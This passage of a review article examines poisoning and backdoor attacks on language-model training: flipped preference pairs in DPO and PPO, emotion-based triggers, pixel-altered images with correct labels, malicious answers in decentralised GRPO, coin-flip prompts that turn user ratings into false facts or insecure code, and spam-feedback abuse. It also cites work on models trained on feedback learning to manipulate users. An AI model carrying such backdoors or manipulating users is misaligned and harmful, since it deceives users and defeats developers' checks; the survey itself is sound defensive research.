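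Wu and colleagues suggest that the DPO loss may explain this gap, because it depends only on how far one answer's probability has moved relative to the other's. The loss can therefore fall even when both answers become less likely. For example, any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the attacker's answer might start at e^−60 and the ordinary one at e^−55. If training moves them to e^−62 and e^−70, the loss falls and the attacker's answer becomes much more likely than the ordinary one, although both are less likely than before. The model's output then depends on all the other possible answers, which aren't in the pair.

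The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because it measured the preference on training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts. The models may have memorised the pairs without learning a general preference. Comparing the probabilities of poisoned and ordinary answers on new prompts would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

### Poison in more than one stage

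Sanderson and colleagues studied attackers who can poison several stages of training. Their supervised data included 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Adding a trigger phrase to the prompt and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer in 90 of these examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Subsequent DPO or PPO on clean data cut that rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would think the backdoor was gone.

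Poisoning the later stage with the same trigger brought it back. The table shows DPO results for the smallest model tested, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Poisoned refusals in supervised data | Flipped comparisons in DPO data | Harmful answers to triggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 1.5% of the data in DPO alone and 0.5% plus 1% across both stages as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while half a percent of Anthropic's roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons is about 212. If they used all of those comparisons, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO attack about 640, so the advantage of splitting is larger than it appears from the percentages.

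The researchers report that, with PPO, poisoning either stage alone was not enough, but poisoning 2% of refusals and 5% of the reward model's comparisons together made larger models comply with many triggered requests. This fits the explanation about exploration, because the supervised poison teaches the model to write the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model then favours. The evidence that the reward-model attack fails alone is somewhat unclear, because the grid of results showing this is labelled as the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which the text describes as entirely resistant even to the combined attack.

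A clean DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed a backdoor planted before it, and poisoning the reward model did not restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO with a poisoned reward model.

The strong results come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger at each stage, although the paper presents the threat as coming from several attackers. With two independent triggers, the later one had a much larger effect. A clean reward model gave answers to untriggered requests an average score of 1.14. The trigger planted in supervised data lowered this to 0.44, the one planted in DPO data lowered it to −5.23, and using both had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. Attackers who don't know about each other would therefore be unlikely to strengthen each other's attacks.

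### Triggers that generalise

A backdoor triggered by a secret word works only for people who know the word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a category of language as the trigger instead. They wanted a model to help with violent requests when the user sounded angry. They generated thousands of angry sentences, grouped them by their representations inside a language model, and put a typical sentence from each group into the poisoned data to cover the range of angry language with a limited number of examples.

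The researchers tested the finished models on angry sentences that had not appeared in training. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger in the poisoned data | Triggers seen in training | New angry sentences | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One rare word | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
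| 1% | 100 random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| 1% | 100 typical angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| 10% | One rare word | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 2,000 random angry sentences | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 2,000 typical angry sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

With typical sentences, the backdoor worked about as well on new wording as on wording from the training data. At a 10% poisoning rate, it also worked 86.9% of the time on angry sentences about topics the training data hadn't covered. In simulated conversations where the model first refused a violent request, an angry follow-up activated the backdoor within three attempts 75% of the time.

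The angry triggers don't account for all of these success rates. Models poisoned with a rare word gave harmful answers to about half of the violent requests with angry sentences, even though those requests didn't contain the rare word. Either the rare-word backdoor had spread to other prompts or the models often complied with violent requests anyway. The gain over the rare-word attack better measures the effect of the angry examples. It was 24 percentage points at 1% poison and 34 at 10%.

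### Altered images with correct labels

In all the attacks described so far, a careful reviewer could in principle find comparisons with the wrong answer marked as better. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, avoided such errors when they attacked models that answer questions about images. Every poisoned comparison has a sensible question, two plausible answers and the correct preference. Only the image is altered, with pixel changes that are hard to see.

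In one test, the attacker wants the model to call a red traffic light green. The poisoned records show green lights and correctly prefer "green" to "red". To construct them, the attacker needs the starting model's weights, which are public for many models. DPO changes those weights slightly for each record, and the attacker can calculate how the pixels affect that change. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until training on the correct label for a green light also pushes the model towards saying "green" when it sees an unaltered image of a red one. The attacker then keeps the records with the strongest predicted effect.

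The table compares this attack with label flipping on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. It shows the share of unaltered test images for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Training data | Trump identified as Biden, 2% poison | Red car called blue, 5% poison | Red light called green, 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to pixels | 2.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
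| Optimised pixels, random choice of records | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Optimised pixels, best records | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Flipped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Poisoning therefore worked almost as well with correct labels as with flipped ones. The models also stayed accurate on the kind of images used for the poison, such as green lights. Both attacks used the attacker's knowledge of the target images, and the pixel attack also needed the model's weights, which an ordinary annotator may not have. A developer who starts from a private model would be harder to attack in this way.

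### Why the results disagree

These studies found poisoning rates from 1% to about 5% sufficient, but 10% was barely enough in the BenchDoor test. The table shows the many other ways the experiments differed.

| Work and final training method | Poisoning rate | Supervised stage | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | About 5% | Also poisoned | Harmfulness of triggered answers, scored by a clean reward model | Backdoor survives |
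| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% | Also poisoned | Target mentioned in the wanted tone | At least 10% of answers in 18 of 24 attacks |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 5% | Clean | Harmful answer, checked by hand | Near 0% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2% | Clean | Harmful answer, checked by hand | 100% |
| Dutta and colleagues, PPO | 1% | Also poisoned | Harmful answer to a new trigger, judged by GPT-4.1 | 57% to 66% |
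| Wu and colleagues, DPO | 10% | Clean | Negative opinion that nobody asked for | 7% to 30% |
| Jian and Yang, DPO | 2% or 5% | Starts from a released model | Wrong answer to a short question | 67% to 98% |

Poison in the supervised stage probably explains much of the disagreement about PPO. All three attacks that got through a reward model had poisoned the supervised data. Rando and Tramèr state that their attack also works with clean supervised data, which conflicts with Sanderson and colleagues' result at the same poisoning rate. The measure of success may explain some of this conflict, because an average harmfulness score can shift when a few answers get much worse, even if the model still refuses most triggered requests.

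Dutta and colleagues put all their poison into violent requests, so their success with 1% poison also fits what Rando and Tramèr found about narrow topics. Dutta and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of normal inputs, so the policy already produced many harmful answers that a poisoned reward model could reinforce. In their tests, DPO was only slightly more vulnerable than PPO. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the success rate on new triggers with 10% poison was 76.0% after DPO and 69.2% after PPO.

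The three DPO experiments that started from clean models differ mainly in what the attacker wanted. In the image test, the model chooses between two short answers that the starting model had produced, so making one more likely than the other nearly determines its answer. The backdoor only extends a chat model's usual compliance to requests that it should refuse. BenchDoor's attacker wanted a new opinion to appear in long answers to open questions, where a preference between two fixed texts is less predictive of what the model will write.

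Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that reward models with 770 million parameters were vulnerable, and Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion. When Sanderson and colleagues trained with PPO, their smallest model resisted an attack that worked on larger ones. Among the image models, the smaller Qwen was easier to attack on traffic lights and the larger one on cars. Most of these studies varied the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so they can't separate the effect of the proportion of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

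### Filtering and detection

Many filters look for examples that stand out from the rest of the data, so they are suited to catching an attack that repeats one strange word thousands of times. In Dutta and colleagues' comparison, the rare-word trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, by 59%. Their angry sentences raised it by 2.7%, and each appeared only two to four times.

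They tested six existing defences against their attack on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows the share of triggered requests that got harmful answers.

| Defence | Method | Triggers seen in training | New triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| ONION | Removes words that make a text less fluent | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes examples with unusual internal representations | 74.1% | 72.5% |
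| Activation clustering | Groups examples by internal activity and removes suspicious groups | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| BEEAR | Retrains the model against internal changes that cause harmful answers | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| WAG | Averages the model's weights with those of other models | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| CleanGen | Compares word choices with a reference model while the model is answering | 73.3% | 72.3% |

Dutta and colleagues call weight averaging only marginally effective, although it reduced the attack's success by about a third. The model still gave harmful answers to triggered requests far more often than to normal inputs, for which the rate was 18%. The defences that filter data did worse, even though they had many poisoned records to find, about one in ten.

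The researchers also had GPT-5.2 audit the data with three levels of information. At the first level, they told it only how backdoors work in general. At the second, they added that the triggers were emotional, and at the third, they also described what the poisoned text tended to look like. Detection improved and false alarms fell with each level, but a real defender would have to guess which kind of trigger to look for.

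Wu and colleagues tested two filters on BenchDoor's supervised data. One flagged text with high perplexity, and the other flagged examples that the trained model fitted badly. At a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. The second filter did even worse. It ranked a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one 2.9% of the time in one task and 0.0% in the other two, compared with 50% for random guessing.

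The filter was almost always wrong because the poisoned examples followed a simple pattern, which the model learned better than it learned the honest examples. Reversing the filter would make it almost always right, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may help. But a defender wouldn't know in advance which direction to use, and removing everything that a model fits well would also remove a lot of good data.

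They didn't run these filters on preference pairs, but the same problem could arise there. Both DPO models had learned to favour the attacker's answer in almost every poisoned pair. The trimmed fit that Mandal and colleagues proposed for preference data removes the records to which the fitted model assigns the lowest probability. If a large network had learned the poisoned pairs, this method would probably keep them and discard honest disagreements between people. The method's guarantees are for a much simpler model with fixed features, which can't learn exceptions so easily.

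Someone who checks only labels would also miss Jian and Yang's poisoned images, because every label is correct. For the same reason, robust DPO losses that correct for flipped labels have nothing to correct.

### Rewards from automatic checks

If a developer can't reliably find poisoned preferences, another option is to train without them. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) often uses such rewards. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the checker scores each one, and every answer receives an advantage,

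A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes all the words in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Sanderson and colleagues call this method "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses no outside preference labels.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) describe an attack on decentralised GRPO, a form of training in which several parties' computers write answers, share them with one another and then update their own copies of the model. A malicious participant submits answers with correct results but adds unwanted content to the reasoning. The checker looks only at the format and the final result, so it gives these answers the full reward. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so training reinforces the unwanted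 content along with the correct calculation.

For example, a group might have 12 answers, three of them from an attacker whose answers are always correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Correct answers among the nine honest ones | Advantage of a correct answer | Attacker's share of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 9 | 0 | 25% |

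The attack is strongest on prompts that the honest models usually get wrong, because the attacker then supplies most of the answers worth learning from. If every answer in a group is correct, none has an advantage and the models learn nothing from the group.

In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each attack five times over 100 rounds of training. One attack added a fixed phrase to the reasoning, and within about 40 rounds the phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers. Another taught them a false sum in about 90% of cases. In a programming attack, more than half of the honest models' solutions came to include a software library that the attacker could control. The last attack submitted correct but needlessly long answers, and the honest models' answers more than doubled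 in length, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

The attacker didn't alter any rewards in this experiment. The checker scored every answer correctly by its own rules, but those rules covered only part of what the models were learning. According to the paper, more detailed checks of individual steps might not help much, because they don't evaluate every word either.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defences. One uses the probability of the words in a shared answer to check whether the participants' own model could plausibly have produced it. This works best when all participants use the same model. The other asks a separate language model to judge the answers. The two defences stopped up to 100% of poisoned answers in the attacks that changed content, but neither could reliably tell a maliciously long answer from an honest one. A limit on length reduces that problem,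 though the right limit depends on the task.

Sanderson and colleagues cite this attack but exclude it, because they assume that a single trusted organisation does the training. Under that assumption, nobody else can submit answers, and their claim about preference labels holds. That claim doesn't cover the data that the organisation uses before GRPO. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in supervised fine-tuning would survive GRPO. A checker that looks only at final results wouldn't penalise a backdoor that leaves those results correct, so training might not remove it.

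## Experiments in which the attacker can only prompt and rate

Unlike the attackers in the preference-data experiments, an ordinary chatbot user can only type prompts and rate the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that, by putting a false claim in the prompt, such a user can get the model to repeat it and then reward an answer the model would not otherwise give. The user gives the model a true sentence and a false one, and asks it to flip a coin and reply with one of them. The user upvotes the false sentence when it appears, and can also downvote the true one. If the company later trains the model on its users' ratings, other people become more likely to get the false answer.

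### Why the attacker asks for a coin flip

Hilel and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, which learns from single ratings. For a prompt x, an answer y and a rating f, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, the loss is

1 − σ( f · β · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − z ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the copy on that prompt. σ(u) is 1/(1 + e^−u), and β is a constant. When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and z are both zero. At that point, a rating pushes the logarithm of the answer's probability up or down with strength β/4, which is 0.025 for the paper's β of 0.1.

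That strength is the same for every answer, but it shifts some answers less than others. Suppose the model has only two possible replies and gives the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is the log-odds of the false reply over the true one. A small increase in s raises log p by 1 − p times as much, so an upvote raises s in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker can upvote the false reply only when it appears, which happens with probability p.

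| Chance of the false reply, p | Pull of one upvote, 1 − p | Average pull per attempt, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

An attacker who ordered the model to repeat the false sentence would be in the bottom row, where training would barely change the model because it would already be doing what the rating rewards. The top row is less of a problem for the attacker, who can keep asking and rate only the rare false reply. Training moves the model furthest per attempt, on average, when the true and false replies are equally likely, and downvoting the true reply whenever it appears doubles that average.

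Models seem to follow the coin-flip instruction well enough for the attack to work. On a workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave the false reply to the attack prompt 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. Even at 68%, the average pull is 0.22.

The attack must also change the model's responses to people who never mention a coin. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a sentence more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after a similar one. Hilel and colleagues therefore tested a second version of the attack that adds an ordinary question, such as "What is Wag?", to the end of the coin-flip prompt. Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that the effect will spread to other prompts. In the paper's three sample records, the false option is always the one for heads, so a model could satisfy those ratings just by learning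 to choose heads, and only testing can show whether it learns more.

### False facts, false news and insecure code

The first target was "Wag", an invented animal said to live in the African jungle. Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users' ratings. They then gave the model pairs of statements and checked which one it assigned the higher probability.

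| Attack | Share of questions in which the model preferred the false statement |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Coin flip | 51% |
| Coin flip followed by the question | 65% |
| Attacker writes the training records directly | 97% |

So what the model learned also affected its answers to questions without a coin, and the effect was larger when the attacker had included the question. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, close to its score before training, so a developer who ran only that kind of test would not notice the change.

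In the next experiment, the false statements concerned things the model already knew about. They included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 and an emergency interest rate rise of 1.5 percentage points by the Federal Reserve. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the model preferred the false news in 80.7% of questions, while the poster gives 86.7%. The baseline was 34%, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up. By the revision's figure, the attack added about 47 percentage points, fewer than the 60 it added for the invented animal.

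The last target was a security flaw. A program normally checks a website's certificate when it connects, but one setting in a popular Python library switches this check off, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. The prompt asked for code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange, with the unsafe setting included if a coin flip came up heads and left out if it came up tails. In the first version of the paper, 40% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned, and the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. The revised version also reports that 60% of the model's answers were insecure when it wrote code without being given options to choose from.

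### Weak results in free text and with DPO

The invented facts rarely appeared when the model wrote its own answers. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000, only 16% of answers to open questions contained them. The rates in the poster are 11% for invented animals and 8% for fake news, both at the largest training sizes. An attacker could therefore mislead ordinary users far less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

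As in the DPO test by Wu and colleagues, a learned preference between two texts carried over only partly to the model's own answers. The code attack may have worked better because the model would have written a request to the exchange anyway, and the attacker only needed it to add one setting.

Two details of the free-text test make the comparison less direct. GPT-4o scored each answer, with a weight of 0.7 for stating the false claim and 0.3 for subtler signs of its influence. An answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above, so one that only hinted at the claim could not qualify. The researchers also trained the models for this test at a fifth of the learning rate and for three passes over the data instead of one, because KTO otherwise made the models collapse. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training rather than the type of question.

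The attack had only a small effect with DPO. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* concludes that the vulnerability is "not loss-specific", which is true if it means that the effect did not disappear. But these results are much less worrying for a company that trains with DPO than for one that trains with KTO. DPO also needs pairs of answers, so someone would first have to pair an upvoted reply with a downvoted reply to the same prompt.

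The trained models had about 7 billion parameters, and the targets were two invented animals, four news items and one security flaw. Hilel and colleagues also only simulated the attack. They describe the answers as samples from the model, but according to their appendix, a script assembled the training records from stored sentences and assigned the ratings. This probably matters little for the invented facts, because a model that obeyed the coin-flip prompt would produce the same text. However, the researchers did not test the attack by prompting a commercial chatbot and waiting for its next update. They note that companies may already filter out such feedback, and say that they contacted the major providers.

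### Prompts that exploit the reward model

An attacker can influence training without rating anything if the prompts for the policy update come from users, because the attacker's prompts affect which answers the reward model scores. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this method in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* to make a model more toxic whenever a particular name, such as a politician's, came up.

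1. The attacker looks for prompts containing the name that lead a model to write toxic answers which still get a high reward.
2. Several accounts submit these prompts as ordinary conversations.
3. During training, the model answers the prompts, the reward model scores the toxic answers highly, and the update makes such answers more likely when the name appears.

Chen and colleagues found such prompts either by selecting them from existing prompts or by adding an optimised prefix and putting the desired sentence in the prompt itself, since language models tend to repeat text they have just read. The attacker didn't need access to the target model or its reward model. Prompts chosen at random didn't work, so the attack depends on finding errors in the reward model, not just on repeating the name.

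Ten simulated users supplied 1% of the prompts. The models' toxicity scores rose by 26.5% to 226.9% when the name appeared and stayed low when it didn't. These are relative increases, so a rise of 226.9% would take a score of 0.05 to 0.16, or a score of 0.2 to 0.65. The tests covered three reward models and four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, which is a narrow basis for the abstract's claim that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" for any model that trains on user prompts.

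As in the attack by Blagoev and colleagues on automatic checkers, nobody falsifies a reward, so a defence that removes suspicious ratings would have nothing to remove.

An attacker who uses a few accounts to reward bad behaviour may also fail to affect other users, because a model that can tell which users reward it may behave normally with everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied models trained on simulated user feedback. Even if only a very small fraction of users reward manipulative answers, training may produce a model that manipulates those users. The paper lists deliberate poisoning among the possible sources of such feedback.

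### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

In Hilel and colleagues' main experiment, one user would have to supply 10% of all ratings, which is impossible at a service with millions of users. The attack is realistic only if a few hundred false ratings still work when mixed with many more honest ones.

To test this, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. The revised paper reports 73% success for fake news with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The text of the first version gives the same result for 1,000 poisoned examples, so the figure of 100 needs confirmation. The first version also reports 85% success with 1,000 poisoned examples among 2,000 ordinary ones. Measured against the baselines, the gain from poisoning fell from 58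 to 41 percentage points with five times as much ordinary data. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the gain wouldn't have changed, and if only their share mattered, it would probably have fallen much further.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from a different stage of training, pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as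 much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

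A fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough if the clean data doesn't contradict them. When an attacker lowers the average rating of a news story, every honest rating of that story pulls the average back, so the share of false ratings determines the result. But if a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, none of the million other documents the model reads trains it to write ordinary text after that phrase.

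Later experiments found limits to this rule. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poisoned behaviour was to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. This minimum appears to depend on the batch size, which was 128 examples per update. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect weakened once the total exceeded 64,000 examples, above which an average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted among up to 400,000 clean ones.

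An attack could also fail when too much of the data was poisoned. A small Gemma model trained on 15,000 examples, all of them poisoned, never showed the behaviour. Souly and colleagues had similarly found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suggested that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma model didn't learn the behaviour from longer training either.

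The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on what the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and gave backdoors in agents as an example. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training text, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 0.8% of prompts after all later training. With 2,500 documents the figure was 1.4%, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1% it was 20%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise, but both rates are low.

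| Work | Stage of training | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 | 0.00016% of the text | Gibberish after the trigger |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | 50,000 | 0.01% of the text | Almost no effect |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | Fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.4% | Answers in German in up to 42% to 62% of cases |
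| Hilel and colleagues, revised version | Ratings | 100 | 1% | False news preferred in 73% of questions |

### From pretraining to ratings

Souly and colleagues didn't test ratings, and their result might not carry over to them for several reasons. Their attacker wrote every poisoned document in full, while a user who can only prompt and rate has to get the model to produce the text. Pretraining makes the model more likely to produce the poisoned text, while KTO and DPO compare the model with a frozen copy. A developer may also train a reward model on the ratings and then use it to train the policy.

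The most important difference is probably how much honest data opposes the attack. An attacker who uses a secret trigger faces no opposition, but one who wants to change the answer to an ordinary question competes with everyone else who asks it. If 100 false ratings support a claim about the S&P 500 and 300 honest users upvote correct answers to the same question, the honest ratings may win. Honest ratings of unrelated answers, such as poems and recipes, would not do much to counter the false ones, even if there were a million of them.

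Hilel and colleagues did not test this competition. Their ordinary data was unrelated to the false claims, and Zephyr had already trained on it, so they expected it to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Their result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that unrelated feedback gives little protection. The attack is most plausible for subjects that few honest users ask about, such as an obscure company or a rarely used piece of software.

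*PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models on poisoned preference data, found that the effect of an attack grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate. This doesn't establish that the share of poisoned examples matters rather than their number, because, as Souly and colleagues point out, earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning, including this one, didn't vary the mixture in a way that could separate the two. *PoisonBench* also found that larger models were not inherently more resistant, so the small size of Hilel and colleagues' models is no reason to assume that larger ones would be safe.

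### Limits on accounts and on what feedback counts

How much a limit on each account would help depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of false ratings or a fixed share of all ratings. Suppose a company trains on a million ratings and accepts at most ten a day from each account. If 100 false ratings are enough, a single account can submit them in ten days. If the attacker needs 1% of all ratings, or 10,000, submitting them would take 34 accounts about a month.

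Researchers have studied such limits on public leaderboards, where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests limiting how much each account can do in a given period, for example to the level of the median honest user. The paper also considers detecting malicious voters by their votes, since they favour particular models more often than honest visitors do. This is harder with chatbot ratings because users ask different questions, which leaves less to compare than when everyone votes on the same set of models. An honest expert who keeps correcting the same mistake could look much like an attacker.

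Limits per account also depend on accounts being hard to get. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an open system on three blockchains in which anyone can review AI agents. The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had a shared source of funds, a sign that one person controls them. These made up 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, and many agents had no reviews left once the flagged reviewers' reviews were removed. A shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud, and a commercial chatbot can ask for a phone number or a payment card. But the figures suggest that an account limit would achieve little where new accounts are almost free.

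A company could also discard ratings on suspicious prompts. Hilel and colleagues' sample prompts are easy to recognise because each asks for a coin flip and prescribes what to do on heads and on tails, but an attacker could reword the request for a random choice. A broader filter might ignore a rating when the answer repeats a sentence from the prompt, but it would also discard honest feedback on tasks such as proofreading. It would miss the code attack, in which the prompt names only a setting and the model writes the program. These filters are only proposals, and the coin-flip experiments did not include any.

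Companies can reduce the influence of ratings without identifying attackers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers found that models trained to predict user ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and gave it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The developers now use predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. They did this to prevent reward hacking and didn't test it against an attacker. A false rating would probably have less effect, but it could still influence which answers the model learns from.

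As Sanderson and colleagues argue, training only on automatic checks would remove the rating channel. It would not necessarily remove what a model had already learned. In the agent experiment with 0.1% poison, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 24.2% of prompts before training on automatic rewards and on 20.0% afterwards. Further training on clean data has had better results. In tests by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, although the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test it on behaviour learned from ratings.

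## What has been observed in deployed systems

The clearest evidence of attacks on a deployed learner's feedback comes from email. Webmail services learn partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google used these clicks in Gmail's early years. The system counted spam and legitimate messages from each sending address and domain, using both its own classifications and users' clicks. It turned the counts into a reputation score and sent everything from sources with a very low score to the spam folder. A spammer with enough accounts could therefore click "Not Spam" on their own messages and improve the reputation of the servers that sent them. A separate learning system inferred new filtering rules from users' reports.

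Honest users provide little feedback to counter this. Taylor and colleagues complain that many people rarely or never use the buttons, and that many hardly ever check the spam folder for mistakes.

### False "not spam" reports

Spammers did exploit this weakness. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that bots were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method, which groups similar accounts, flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a reported false positive rate of 0.17%. With that many accounts, a limit on each one would do little. The count indicates the scale of the attack, but not how much extra spam reached inboxes.

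Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, describes similar attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning*. He writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter, and that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any of the attempts changed the filter.

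He recommends three defences:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or IP addresses, or give less weight to each further report from the same user.
- Run the newly trained filter on the same mail as the old one and compare their decisions before release.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly.

The fixed set can catch only mistakes on the kinds of mail it contains. A comparison of two filters covers all current mail, but someone still has to decide whether a change in the results is an improvement.

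False reports can also send legitimate mail, such as a competitor's newsletter, to the spam folder. Few people open that folder, so few honest reports correct the mistake. A bandit learner has the same problem when it stops pulling an arm with a falsely low average, because it then gets no new rewards from that arm to correct the average. False "not spam" votes are easier to correct, because recipients see the spam in their inboxes and can report it, which lowers the sender's reputation again.

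Bursztein calls such attacks on legitimate content "feedback weaponization" and reproduces a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor. In his most prominent example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app. This shows that people will coordinate false ratings, but not that they manipulated a learning system, since one-star ratings lower an app's average whether or not any system learns from them.

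### Tay

It is much less clear that learning played a role in the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had designed Tay to imitate a young American woman and to learn from its conversations. Within hours, users got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted some of them, then took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about drugs and repeated one message over and over, and Microsoft took it offline again.

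Microsoft apologised on 25 March 2016 in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas case study series, quotes the post's explanation that some users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability in Tay. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes an earlier statement that users had tried to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Neither statement identifies the vulnerability.

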